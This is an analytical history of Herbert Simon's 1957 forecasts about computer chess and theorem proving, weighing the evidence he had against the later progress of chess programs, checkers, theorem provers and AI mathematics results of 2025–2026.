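By November 1957 no program had played a good game of chess or proved a theorem that mathematicians wanted, so the forecasts depended on how fast the programs would improve. In 1998 Simon told William Rapaport, a computer scientist who had asked about the chess prediction, that the reasons were in the original talk. Simon had given them there in half a sentence about existing programs and the speed of research. Newell, Shaw and Simon published other arguments before and after the talk that could support the forecasts, and a sympathetic reader could add that computers were getting faster.

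| Argument | Who made it, and when |
|---|---|
| Research is progressing quickly | Simon, November 1957, as a reason for the predictions |
| One theory of problem solving covers many subjects | Simon, November 1957, but not as a reason for the ten-year limit |
| Heuristics have cut huge searches down to size and will do so again | Newell, Shaw and Simon made the first half of the argument in February 1957 and came close to the second in September 1958 |
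| Better machines will help people build still better ones | Newell, Shaw and Simon, October 1958 |
| Computers are getting faster | A reconstruction, which Simon did not list among his reasons |

### How many measurements the rate rested on

Simon named six examples in the talk but gave only one level of performance for each, so they provide baselines but no measured rate of improvement.

The Logic Theorist went from index cards in January 1956 to 38 machine proofs by February 1957. This shows that the group could get a design running quickly, but it doesn't show how fast a running program improved. Simon came closest to claiming an improvement in his September 1957 letter to Russell, but he gave only one running time, with no other to compare it to.

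People who played Samuel's checkers program thought it improved with practice. It was probably the only program before the speech that clearly got better without a person rewriting it. But Simon cited how well it played, not its improvement.

Even with a measured rate of progress, the forecast would also have needed an estimate of how far programs still had to go, and a program can make early progress much faster than later progress. Minsky gave a general reason to expect this in his 1960 survey. A program that improves itself by small adjustments is like a climber who always steps uphill. In hard problems, he thought, most small changes make no difference and a few make a large one, so the climber spends most of the time wandering on flat ground. He called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills. He also expected little from simply storing past experience, because a large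 search produces too many new situations for the old ones to recur often.

Newell, Shaw and Simon had found a similar plateau in their own program and presented it at the Los Angeles conference more than eight months before the speech. If a set of heuristics soon stops solving new problems, its early rate of success can't support a ten-year forecast. Such a forecast depends on how often people invent a better set, and by November 1957 the group had one set running on a computer.

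The plateau does allow a more hopeful reading. The Logic Theorist found most of its proofs within a few minutes, so each new set of heuristics might quickly produce more results, and ten years is long enough to invent several sets. But nobody knew how many it would take to prove an important theorem, and Simon did not make his predictions conditional on inventing enough of them.

### Cutting the search again

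Heuristics had apparently reduced a search from hundreds of thousands of years to minutes. If one round of heuristics had saved so much time, a few more might be enough for chess or serious mathematics. The group came close to arguing this in its September 1958 RAND paper.

But the first saving was so large because the British Museum algorithm was so inefficient. Once the Logic Theorist worked backward from the goal and matched expressions, most of the obvious waste was gone. The similarity test, which the group added to these methods, saved about a third of the computing time. It was a minor refinement, so this result doesn't prove that further heuristics couldn't produce large savings. But it is the only measurement of how much a further heuristic saved, and it is far less than another factor of a million.

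A heuristic helps far more if it reduces the number of choices at every step than if it reduces the computation each step takes. A chess program that can score 810,000 final positions can look four half-moves ahead if it considers all thirty legal moves each time. If it considers seven, as Bernstein's program did, it can look seven half-moves ahead, and with three, about twelve. This is a good reason to think selection was the right thing to work on.

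The program's selection of moves also has to be very reliable. If the moves it considers include the best one 95% of the time, they will include it on every turn of a forty-move game only 13% of the time. At 99%, the figure rises to 67%. Missing the best move often does little harm, because the second best may be nearly as good, but a world champion is the opponent most likely to exploit the mistake. Newell, Shaw and Simon had no games from which to estimate how often their goals would leave out a necessary move.

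### What a faster computer would buy

If each further step multiplies the effort by b, the effort of a search d steps deep grows as b^d. A computer N times as fast can therefore search log N / log b steps deeper in the same time.

It was reasonable to hope that computers would become 1,000 times as fast in ten years, doubling in speed every year, since Stein and Ulam expected a gain of 50 to 100 times within two or three years.

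| Search | Effort multiplies at each step by | Gain from a computer 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Logic proofs, taking a round figure | 10 | 3 steps |
| Chess, all legal moves | 30 | 2 half-moves |
| Chess, seven moves considered each time | 7 | 3.5 half-moves |
| Chess, all legal moves with ideal pruning | About 5.5 | 4 half-moves |

The last row assumes alpha-beta pruning in a program that always examines the best move first. The effort then grows by a factor of roughly the square root of 30 for each half-move. No real program orders its moves that well, so the actual gain would be between two and four half-moves.

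In logic, three more steps would have extended the longest proofs in the main series from three steps to six. That would have been enough to prove more of the theorems in *Principia*, but an important theorem would normally need a far longer proof.

For chess, the calculation leaves out how much better a program plays when it looks further ahead. The retrospective ratings, which are guesses, put Bernstein's program 1,300 to 1,700 points below the world champion. Searching two more half-moves ahead would close that gap only if each added 650 to 850 points, and searching four more would close it only if each added 325 to 425. The games played by 1958 could not show whether deeper search helped that much, because the Los Alamos and Bernstein programs always searched four half-moves ahead and nobody had tried the same program at two depths.

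Pruning could help more than the hardware. With ideal pruning, a search seven half-moves deep ends in about 837,000 positions, hardly more than a search of four without pruning. A program without pruning would need a computer 27,000 times as fast to search those three extra half-moves in the same time. But once a program skips every branch that cannot affect the result, pruning can't save any more, and the program's effort still grows exponentially with depth.

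Minsky calculated that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy, running at the frequency of hard cosmic rays, would take impossibly long to go through all 10^120 possible chess games. He concluded that better hardware alone would not solve all the problems. His calculation rules out perfect play by exhaustive search, but the world champion doesn't play perfectly, and a challenger only has to see a little more than he does. The speed-and-depth formula is therefore a better guide to the forecast, and its result is discouraging but not hopeless.

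By the same formula, a program could gain twenty half-moves from a thousandfold increase in speed only if its effort grew by no more than about 1.4 times per half-move. It would usually have to pick just one or two moves to examine in each position, and pick correctly nearly every time. Faster computers alone would not have made any program that existed in 1957 a champion. They could have made a program with very good heuristics much stronger, so the forecast still depended on how soon someone would invent such heuristics.

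### One theory for many subjects

Simon said in the talk that "the elements of a theory of heuristic (as contrasted with algorithmic) problem solving" now existed. In the extracts that Conversable Economist reprints, he adds that research was explaining how people solve ill-structured problems. If people use the same mechanisms for logic, chess and music, a program that proves theorems is a step toward all three. This may be why Simon set the same time limit for such different achievements.

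Others shared some of this confidence. In a review of early AI forecasts, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) suggests that some AI scientists were optimistic because they thought it might be fairly easy to learn how the mind works. It quotes the writer Newquist, who reports that most researchers expected to solve this problem within years.

At the time of the speech, the evidence for a shared method was mainly one working program in one subject and the idea of means-ends analysis from that summer. Three years later, Minsky doubted that any one simple mechanism would produce an efficient, general problem solver. He expected an intelligent machine to need many mechanisms, arranged in hierarchies. Even a method that worked in every subject would have needed knowledge of each one, as the General Problem Solver did in trigonometry.

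If searching for a proof and searching for a chess move are the same kind of process, the plateau in logic is also evidence about chess. Simon could not consistently count the Logic Theorist's successes as support for the chess forecast while ignoring its limits.

The talk was persuasive partly because of its vocabulary. A listener who accepts that machines already "think", "learn" and "create" will naturally suppose they only need to do more of it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote Bellman's complaint that it was "irresponsible" to use these words without carefully defining them for machines. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

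The word "create" was defensible, since nobody had told the Logic Theorist which steps to use. But the same verb covers a student who finds a two-step proof and a mathematician who founds a new subject. Calling both creative doesn't show how soon a program that could do the first would be able to do the second, which is what the forecast was about.

### The bistable passage

In their October 1958 chess paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon described a difficulty that they expected to become an advantage. People could design more intelligent machines if they could give them instructions in a more powerful language, but a machine has to be fairly intelligent already to understand such a language. They wrote that the field was caught at the "wrong equilibrium of a bistable system".

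A bistable system, such as a light switch, has two resting states. It springs back after a small push and flips after a larger one. The field was in a state where machines were stupid and people had to spell everything out for them. Each advance in machines or languages would make the next a little easier, until the field flipped to a state where machines were both intelligent and easy to instruct.

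The group had some experience of this, since its programming language, IPL, had made the Logic Theorist practicable. But people had designed IPL without help from an intelligent machine, and progress in the following years wasn't especially quick. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that the computer at Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was in use for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, and that debugging and maintenance took up 56 of those hours. One laboratory may not be typical, but its programmers were clearly still in the unfavourable state.

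How far such a process goes depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose every gain leads to a further gain r times as large. If r is 0.5, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, and if r is 0.9, it never exceeds ten times the first gain. The total grows without limit only if r is at least 1. Nobody had a way to measure r in 1958, and IPL was too small a sample to suggest whether it was above or below 1.

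The argument therefore supports a sudden acceleration at an unknown date. It fits poorly with Simon's stated reason, the speed of current research, because ordinary efforts don't yet get very far in a system stuck in the wrong equilibrium. Newell, Shaw and Simon admitted that each advance still took an enormous effort. They published the argument eleven months after the speech, and Simon may or may not have had it in mind when he chose ten years.

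### Did a champion have to resemble a person?

In the same paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon assumed that a successful chess program would have to choose its moves with heuristics broadly like a person's, and would approach a person's complexity. They allowed that there might be some trick for playing chess, as different from human thought as a wheel is from a leg and perhaps very simple, but wrote that nothing of the kind was "in sight". This assumption affects every estimate of how long chess would take.

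The number of chess positions grows so quickly with each move ahead that any good player, human or machine, has to ignore most of them. This was a serious reason to expect chess programs to think like people, but a machine doesn't have to ignore the same positions for the same reasons. Alpha-beta pruning works on any position and requires no understanding of chess. Wang's theorem prover and Samuel's store of checkers positions were also unlike human thought.

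None of these devices played championship chess, so Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that no one had found the trick. They were less justified in treating this as a reason to expect that no one would. The field was only a few years old, so researchers had not searched very far, and the programs that eventually beat the champions did rely on examining far more positions than a person can.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that Simon's idea of the mind as a computer came from working with computers, not from new data about people. Simon largely agreed, but added that the idea would have occurred only to someone already wondering how people process information. He had also written that, because computers do one thing at a time, it was natural to suppose that people do too. If the theory produced some of the resemblance between people and programs in this way, that resemblance was poor evidence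 that a successful chess program would have to be humanlike.

The assumption weakened the forecast more than it supported it. It implied that the group's studies of students led toward a chess champion, but also that the program would have to be as complex as a chess master's thinking, and so very large. Eleven months after the speech, the group had code for two goals. If Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that no shortcut was available, they should have allowed more than ten years, and if they privately hoped for one, they had no evidence of when it would come.

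### The case for Simon and Newell

Simon and Newell had better reasons for confidence than the gaps in this evidence suggest. In eight months they had gone from a set of rules on paper to a first machine proof, which hardly anyone had thought possible, so they could reasonably expect a lot from the next ten years.

The forecasts were also about computers in general. Simon told his audience that other research centres were working on translation, chess, engineering design, music and pattern recognition. If the Pittsburgh chess program was weak, someone at IBM or in Moscow could still write a strong one. The possibility that other groups would succeed is probably the best answer to anyone who judges the forecasts only by the Logic Theorist and the NSS chess program.

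How much that helped depended on how many people joined in and what they worked on. Simon later told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that even McCarthy and Minsky had started from formal logic, with "no glimpse" of heuristic search. He also said that he had tried to interest younger psychologists at his own university from about 1961, but that most "did not become believers". Research in a new field can grow very quickly, but its size in ten years is another uncertainty in the forecast.

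Simon and Newell also had no record of earlier AI forecasts to learn from. In 1957 the term "artificial intelligence" was about two years old, and nobody knew whether ten-year predictions in the field usually came true. Later forecasters can look at Simon and Newell's predictions and allow for the usual optimism.

Newell and Simon already had a small forecasting record. At Dartmouth in 1956, they had expected the Logic Theorist to prove every theorem in the second chapter of *Principia*, but it failed on more than a quarter of those it tried. The shortfall was forgivable, but it came within a year, on a program they had designed and problems they had already studied. That was a reason to be more careful about a forecast that covered ten years and programs that did not yet exist.

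The same information was compatible with a much more cautious view. Stein and Ulam expected much faster computers and still doubted that any machine would play even master chess so soon. Their experience was in some ways more relevant evidence than the Logic Theorist, because they had watched a computer play chess and knew what kinds of mistakes it made.

### Possible, likely and soon

Given unlimited time, an exhaustive search would find a perfect chess move or a proof of any provable statement, which is why Minsky called such problems trivial "in one sense." The predictions were therefore possible in principle regardless of what the Logic Theorist achieved.

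Mathematics has a limit that chess lacks. Dean and Naibo argue that finding proofs is inherently difficult for any computing system, because no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Logicians had known this result since the 1930s, and it didn't rule out Simon's prediction, which needed only one important theorem. But it does mean that no method could be as reliable for mathematics in general as the truth table is for elementary logic.

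The programs were much better evidence that computers would succeed eventually than that they would do so within ten years. The Logic Theorist found short proofs that nobody had programmed into it, and Samuel's program became better at checkers than Samuel. Both ran on machines that were rapidly becoming obsolete. Minsky considered the same kind of evidence in 1960 and wrote that the world was on the threshold of an era that intelligent machines would strongly influence and might dominate. He declined to guess about the future and gave no date.

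The ten-year limit made the forecast a much stronger claim. Suppose someone in 1957 was certain that a computer would become world chess champion within fifty years and thought each year equally likely. That person would have given it a one-in-five chance of happening within ten. Simon gave no odds, but he spoke as though success was considerably more likely than that. To justify this, he needed to know how far the programs were from playing like a champion or proving an important theorem, and how quickly they were improving. The results up to November 1957 did not establish either.

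The results could have supported a more modest prediction. Simon could fairly have told his audience that computers would prove all 52 theorems within a few years, because he, Newell and Shaw thought that most of the ones the Logic Theorist had missed needed only a longer search. Wang's program proved all 52 the next summer.

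## What chess programs and theorem provers did after 1958

The ten years Simon allowed for his forecasts ended in November 1967. By then the best chess program played like an ordinary club player, and no computer had proved an important new theorem. These failures don't by themselves discredit the evidence he had, since a forecast with an 80% chance of coming true is still wrong one time in five. The later programs are more useful for measuring how fast the methods improved, which Simon couldn't do in 1957 because he lacked a series of results.

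### Chess up to 1968

In 1964 Newell and Simon wrote that several groups had built chess programs between 1957 and 1959, around the time of the speech, and that "a period of relative quiescence" followed.

Alan Kotok and other students at MIT wrote the next notable program, with advice from McCarthy. Kotok described it in his 1962 bachelor's thesis and compared its play to that of an amateur with about 100 games' experience. Newell and Simon thought it was probably the best program so far. It had sometimes done well against quite good players who gave it odds such as a queen. This was a sign of progress, since MANIAC had lost to Kruskal when he gave it a queen, but the opponents were different and MANIAC had played on the small board.

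Kotok's program searched only selected moves, as Bernstein's had. It considered four moves for itself, three replies to each, then two moves and two replies, and after that only one move at each level. This gave 48 lines of play, each eight half-moves long. The program could look quite far ahead, but only if both players kept to the moves it had selected as plausible.

In November 1966, a chess program that McCarthy had taken to Stanford began a match by telegraph against one from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. The Moscow program considered every legal move, while the Stanford program considered only some. The Moscow program won two of the four games and drew the others. By the usual account, its programmers had it search three half-moves ahead in two games and five in the other two, and it won the two with the deeper search. Nobody had tried the same chess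 program at two depths by 1958. Four games are very few, but they suggested that a full search could beat a selective one and that extra depth helped.

Mac Hack VI, a program by the MIT student Richard Greenblatt, was evidence on the other side. It used about fifty heuristics to select plausible moves, but it considered up to fifteen moves at the first two levels, far more than Kotok's program did. It also stored the values of positions it had examined, in case it reached them again by another route. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, calls it clearly better than all earlier chess programs and most casual players.

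Mac Hack was also the first program with a proper record against people. In its first tournament, in January 1967, it lost four games and drew one. Later that year, according to a history by Jonathan Schaeffer on ChessBase, it beat a player rated 1,500 and won the Class D prize, for players rated 1,200 to 1,399, at a local tournament. It played in about half a dozen tournaments. Greenblatt recalled that its best results were a win against a player rated 1,720 and a draw with one rated 1,880, and he believed its official rating was 1,523. Mac Hack also beat Dreyfus, who had stressed the NSS program's loss to a child.

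### What the selective programs were missing

Heuristics had worked very well on one part of chess, finding forced checkmates. In 1962 Herbert Simon and P. A. Simon described a method that looked first at the moves that left the opponent the fewest replies. A full search eight moves deep would be infeasible, but Newell and Simon report that the method found a mate at that depth after examining only 52 branches, in a position from one of Edward Lasker's games.

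The method depended on positions in which one player can keep giving check. The other player then has only a few legal replies, so the search tree hardly widens as it deepens. In most positions neither side can force anything, and a program has to judge which of thirty quiet moves is useful.

Experiments by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot suggested why skill at chess was difficult to program. He asked players, from good club members to grandmasters, to think aloud while choosing a move. They probably considered no more than about a hundred positions each, and the number didn't distinguish strong players from weaker ones. But when he showed them a position for a few seconds and asked them to set it up from memory, grandmasters did so perfectly and weaker players made more mistakes.

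Strong players seemed to differ from weaker ones mainly in what they saw on the board before they began to search. The chess programs of the 1950s and 1960s had little of this ability. Newell and Simon admitted that work on chess programs had shed little light on how people use broad ideas such as "a weak king side". A program that searched as few positions as a grandmaster, without a grandmaster's way of seeing the board, was likely to play badly.

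### Measuring the rate

Chess ratings allow a rough test of the forecast. In 1957 the world champion was rated about 2,700, and Bernstein's program, by a retrospective guess, would have rated between 1,000 and 1,400. To close that gap in ten years, programs had to gain 130 to 170 points a year.

| Year | Program | Rating | Average gain per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's | 1,000 to 1,400 (a guess) | |
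| 1967 | Greenblatt's | About 1,520 | 12 to 52 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,200, the level of a master | About 42 |
| 1989 | Deep Thought | 2,500 | 50 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | About 2,800, the level of the champion it beat | About 38 |

The figures mix American and international ratings, and the last three are the levels at which a program reached a milestone, so small differences between the rows mean little. But in every period the rate of improvement was far below the necessary rate. At 40 to 50 points a year, closing a gap of 1,300 to 1,700 points would take between 26 and 43 years, and it actually took 40.

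Progress in the first decade was also very uneven. Little happened for a long period, and then one programmer's work produced a large part of the gain within about a year. Even with ten years of results, a forecaster who projected the average rate of 1957–67 forward would have expected a champion program anywhere between 1990 and 2065, depending on the rating they assumed for Bernstein's program.

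David Levy, a strong player and historian of computer chess, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives Levy's 1971 rating as 2,380, well below the world champion's. In the early 1970s Levy judged that progress in computer chess had been slow and owed much to better hardware.

The first half of that judgement is right, but the second is harder to assess because programs and computers were improving together. Monroe Newborn, who helped to found the American computer chess championship, credited a technique called iterative deepening with taking programs almost to master level within a year or two in the 1970s. The program searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, and uses each search to decide which moves to examine first in the next, which makes alpha-beta pruning more effective. But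 by 1977, as Marsland notes, the leading program, from Northwestern University, was also running on a faster computer, so iterative deepening can't account for all of the improvement.

In 1984, people who knew the field well still disagreed about when a computer would become the unassailed expert on chess. At a conference that year, Newborn expected it in five years, two other programmers said about the end of the century, and Marsland said never, or not until people knew the limits of human skill. All four had far more evidence than Simon, but only two came close.

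### Checkers

Samuel's checkers program had been the best evidence of rapid improvement before 1958, and its 1962 win over Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, made it famous. IBM's publicity at the time called Nealey a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. He didn't win the state title until 1966, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* points out that his tournament results never justified IBM's description. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* still describes the win, but calls Nealey a "self-described" master.

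Nealey was a good player, so the win was an achievement for a program that had been a better-than-average novice a few years earlier. But it was only one game, and Nealey won a rematch the next year. In 1965 the program played the world champion, Walter Hellman, four times by mail and lost every game, although it drew with him once in a hurried game in person.

Samuel's checkers program did not keep improving at its early rate. In May 1977 it played two games against a program that Eric Jensen and Tom Truscott had recently written at Duke University. Samuel (1977) reports in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* that when time ran out, the newer program seemed to have a possible win in both.

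No program became world checkers champion until 1994, when Schaeffer's Chinook took the title after the human champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness. Checkers is much simpler than chess, and its programmers had started with a learning method that worked, yet programs took only three years less to reach the top than they did in chess. Chinook relied mostly on deep search and a large database of endgames computed in advance. Schaeffer's team tuned its evaluation of positions by hand instead of using Samuel's learning method.

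### Proofs up to 1969

Theorem proving improved faster than chess in the 1960s, but mostly through better algorithms, as Wang's work had suggested. In 1960 Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published a procedure for the predicate calculus, the logic of "all" and "some". It assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. Herbrand had shown in the 1930s that if the theorem is provable, some finite list of particular cases of this assumption is contradictory by sentential logic alone. A program can therefore keep adding cases to a list and testing it for a contradiction.

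Davis and Putnam made the test much faster. Suppose the list consists of the statements "p", "not p or q", "not q or r" and "not r". The first means that p is true, so q must be true, so r must be true, which contradicts the last. A truth table for the same problem has eight rows. An earlier program by Paul Gilmore had run for 21 minutes on an IBM 704 without a result on one formula, which Davis and Putnam solved by hand in 30 minutes. Descendants of their procedure are still in use, and one of them settled the question about whole numbers that Dean and Naibo discuss.

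Programs still wasted work producing the cases, most of which were irrelevant to the proof. In 1965, John Alan Robinson removed much of this waste with a rule called resolution. For example, a program might know that everyone who resigns a game loses it and that Ann resigned, and have to prove that Ann lost.

1. The general rule becomes "x did not resign, or x lost".
2. The fact is "Ann resigned".
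3. The denial of the theorem is "Ann did not lose".
4. The first two statements disagree about resigning if x is Ann. Resolution makes that substitution, cancels the two parts that disagree and keeps the rest, "Ann lost".
5. This contradicts the third statement, so the theorem is proved.

The program finds the substitution for x with a routine called unification, so it never has to try other people's names. Unification is closely related to the Logic Theorist's matching, but it can change both expressions rather than only the theorem in memory, and it always finds the most general substitution that makes them agree.

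Robinson's method is an algorithm in the sense of the 1957 papers, because it is certain to find a proof if one exists. It could still take far too long, since each new statement can combine with many others. Larry Wos and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory therefore returned to heuristics, now used with a much better algorithm. They added rules about which statements to combine first, including one that required every step to depend, directly or indirectly, on the denial of the theorem. This kept the search tied to the goal, which was also the purpose of working backward in the Logic Theorist.

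The program that came closest to fulfilling Simon's forecast relied on a person for part of the work. James Guard and colleagues in Princeton built a series of systems called SAM, for semi-automated mathematics, that let a mathematician watch the proof on a screen and steer it. They used the fifth version to work on lattices, structures in which any two elements have a lowest element above both and a highest element below both. The whole numbers form a lattice if "above" means "is a multiple of". The lowest number above both 4 and 6 is then 12, and the highest below both is 2.

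In 1966 the program derived an identity about a class of lattices, now called SAM's lemma. The mathematician operating the program noticed that the identity easily answered a question Robert Bumcrot had left open in a 1965 paper. Guard's group published the result in 1969.

The program produced the lemma before anyone had stated it, so it meets the "discover" part of the forecast better than many more famous results. It also came before the deadline. But it settled a minor question in a specialised subject, which Bumcrot had raised only a year or so earlier, and a person had to guide the search and recognise what the program had found. Hardly any mathematician would have called the lemma important. A modest forecast, that a computer would help to prove a small new theorem within ten years, would have come true.

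### GPS in 1969

The General Problem Solver (GPS) made the most progress in generality. In a 1969 book, George Ernst and Newell described a new version that handled eleven kinds of task, including the missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, simple integrals, measuring water with jugs, continuing a series of letters and parsing sentences. Another was the puzzle of crossing each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once, which Euler had proved impossible, so GPS could only search without finding a solution.

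These results supported the claim that one method could work in several subjects, although chess was not among the eleven tasks. The problems were also mostly easy, and people still had to supply the objects, operators and differences for each one. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, once someone has ranked the largest disc first, means-ends analysis has little left to search.

Specialised programs went much further. James Slagle's SAINT, finished at MIT in 1961, solved 84 of the 86 integration problems he gave it, most of them from MIT calculus examinations. SAINT also used heuristic search and broke goals into subgoals, so it counts in favour of the group's general approach. But its strength came from its knowledge of integration, which was no help in any other subject. By 1969 the shared method had made it slightly easier to start on a new subject, but it had done little to make programs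 expert.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, while Bernstein's program examined about six positions a second. Regan estimates that with good alpha-beta pruning, each extra half-move of depth takes about six times as much computation, so this gain in speed is worth nearly ten extra half-moves. Deep Blue usually searched about twelve half-moves ahead and went much further along forcing lines.

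It had much in common with the programs of 1958. It chose moves by minimax, with a static evaluation and alpha-beta pruning, and it searched further in unsettled positions, as Turing's rules had done.

Programmers tried for two decades to make chess programs consider only a small set of moves chosen for their purpose, then mostly gave up that approach. Cray Blitz, for example, at first discarded some moves in every position, but Marsland writes that the time saved often did not justify the risk, and a faster computer let its programmers stop. In 1980 Belle, which had special hardware for handling positions, convincingly won a playoff against Chaos, one of the last selective programs. Marsland concludes that almost every method "proposed by reputable AI experts failed" at chess, while apparently mechanical ones succeeded.

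That verdict is a little harsh, since Greenblatt's program was selective and the best of its time, and selection was a sensible way to use a slow computer. But the group was wrong to expect that a champion program would have to choose its moves roughly as people do, and the method that did work needed hardware that nobody could have built by 1967.

### The Robbins problem

Seven months before Kasparov's defeat, EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne, solved a problem that had been open since the 1930s. Herbert Robbins had proposed three rules for "or" and "not", the connectives used in chapter 2 of *Principia*. Under two of them, the order and grouping of "or"s don't matter. The third is ¬(¬(p ∨ q) ∨ ¬(p ∨ ¬q)) = p. He asked whether all the other laws of "or" and "not" follow from these.

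A truth table can confirm that the third rule is correct for ordinary statements, but it can't show whether the three rules are enough to derive everything else. The logician Alfred Tarski and his students had tried to answer that question and failed.

EQP found a proof in October 1996, after about eight days of computing. Like the Logic Theorist, it searched through symbolic expressions by making substitutions, and it kept the search manageable with heuristics, such as discarding equations that grew too long. But it also used unification and drew on thirty years of work on handling equations. It was not designed to imitate a student, and it generated and stored far more equations than any person could.

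People had simplified the question as well as posed it. Steve Winker had shown years earlier that proving any one of several simpler conditions would be enough, and EQP proved one of them, without help during the run. The result was much better known than SAM's lemma. It is a reasonable candidate for the first important theorem proved by a computer, though calling it important is rather generous, since few mathematicians outside logic and algebra depended on it.

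### The AI results of 2025 and 2026

In the middle of 2025 the best AI models matched the strongest high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given the model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The paper reports that 63% of the 372 results were complete solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated over eight hours for each of the easy theorems that the Logic Theorist missed.

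On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). By early December, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems in a few months, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

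The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after running several independent checking programs (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein ran a separate check of nearly 1.5 million definitions and lemmas and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Simon had stressed in 1957 that a simple algorithm could verify a proof and that discovering one was the hard part, which still holds for a proof of this size.

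The computer's share of the discovery varied. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises reporting that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt, while Alpöge had guided Claude for months. Alpöge's work with Claude resembles the arrangement with SAM more than that with the Logic Theorist, though the machine's contribution was far larger. People had also chosen and stated the problems. On a strict reading, Simon's forecast required the computer to discover the theorem as well as prove it, but a proof of this length must contain a great many new lemmas.

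The new models have very little of the 1958 programs' machinery, and nobody wrote a similarity test or a table of differences for them. They learned mathematics from an enormous amount of human writing and from practice on problems, and the same model can work in number theory, geometry or fluid mechanics. They are therefore closer than GPS ever was to the general problem solver it was meant to be. They also support Simon's general claim that a solver needs good judgement about which steps to try. But they gained that judgement through training, which is more like how Samuel's program adjusted its own weights than how Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote their heuristics by hand.
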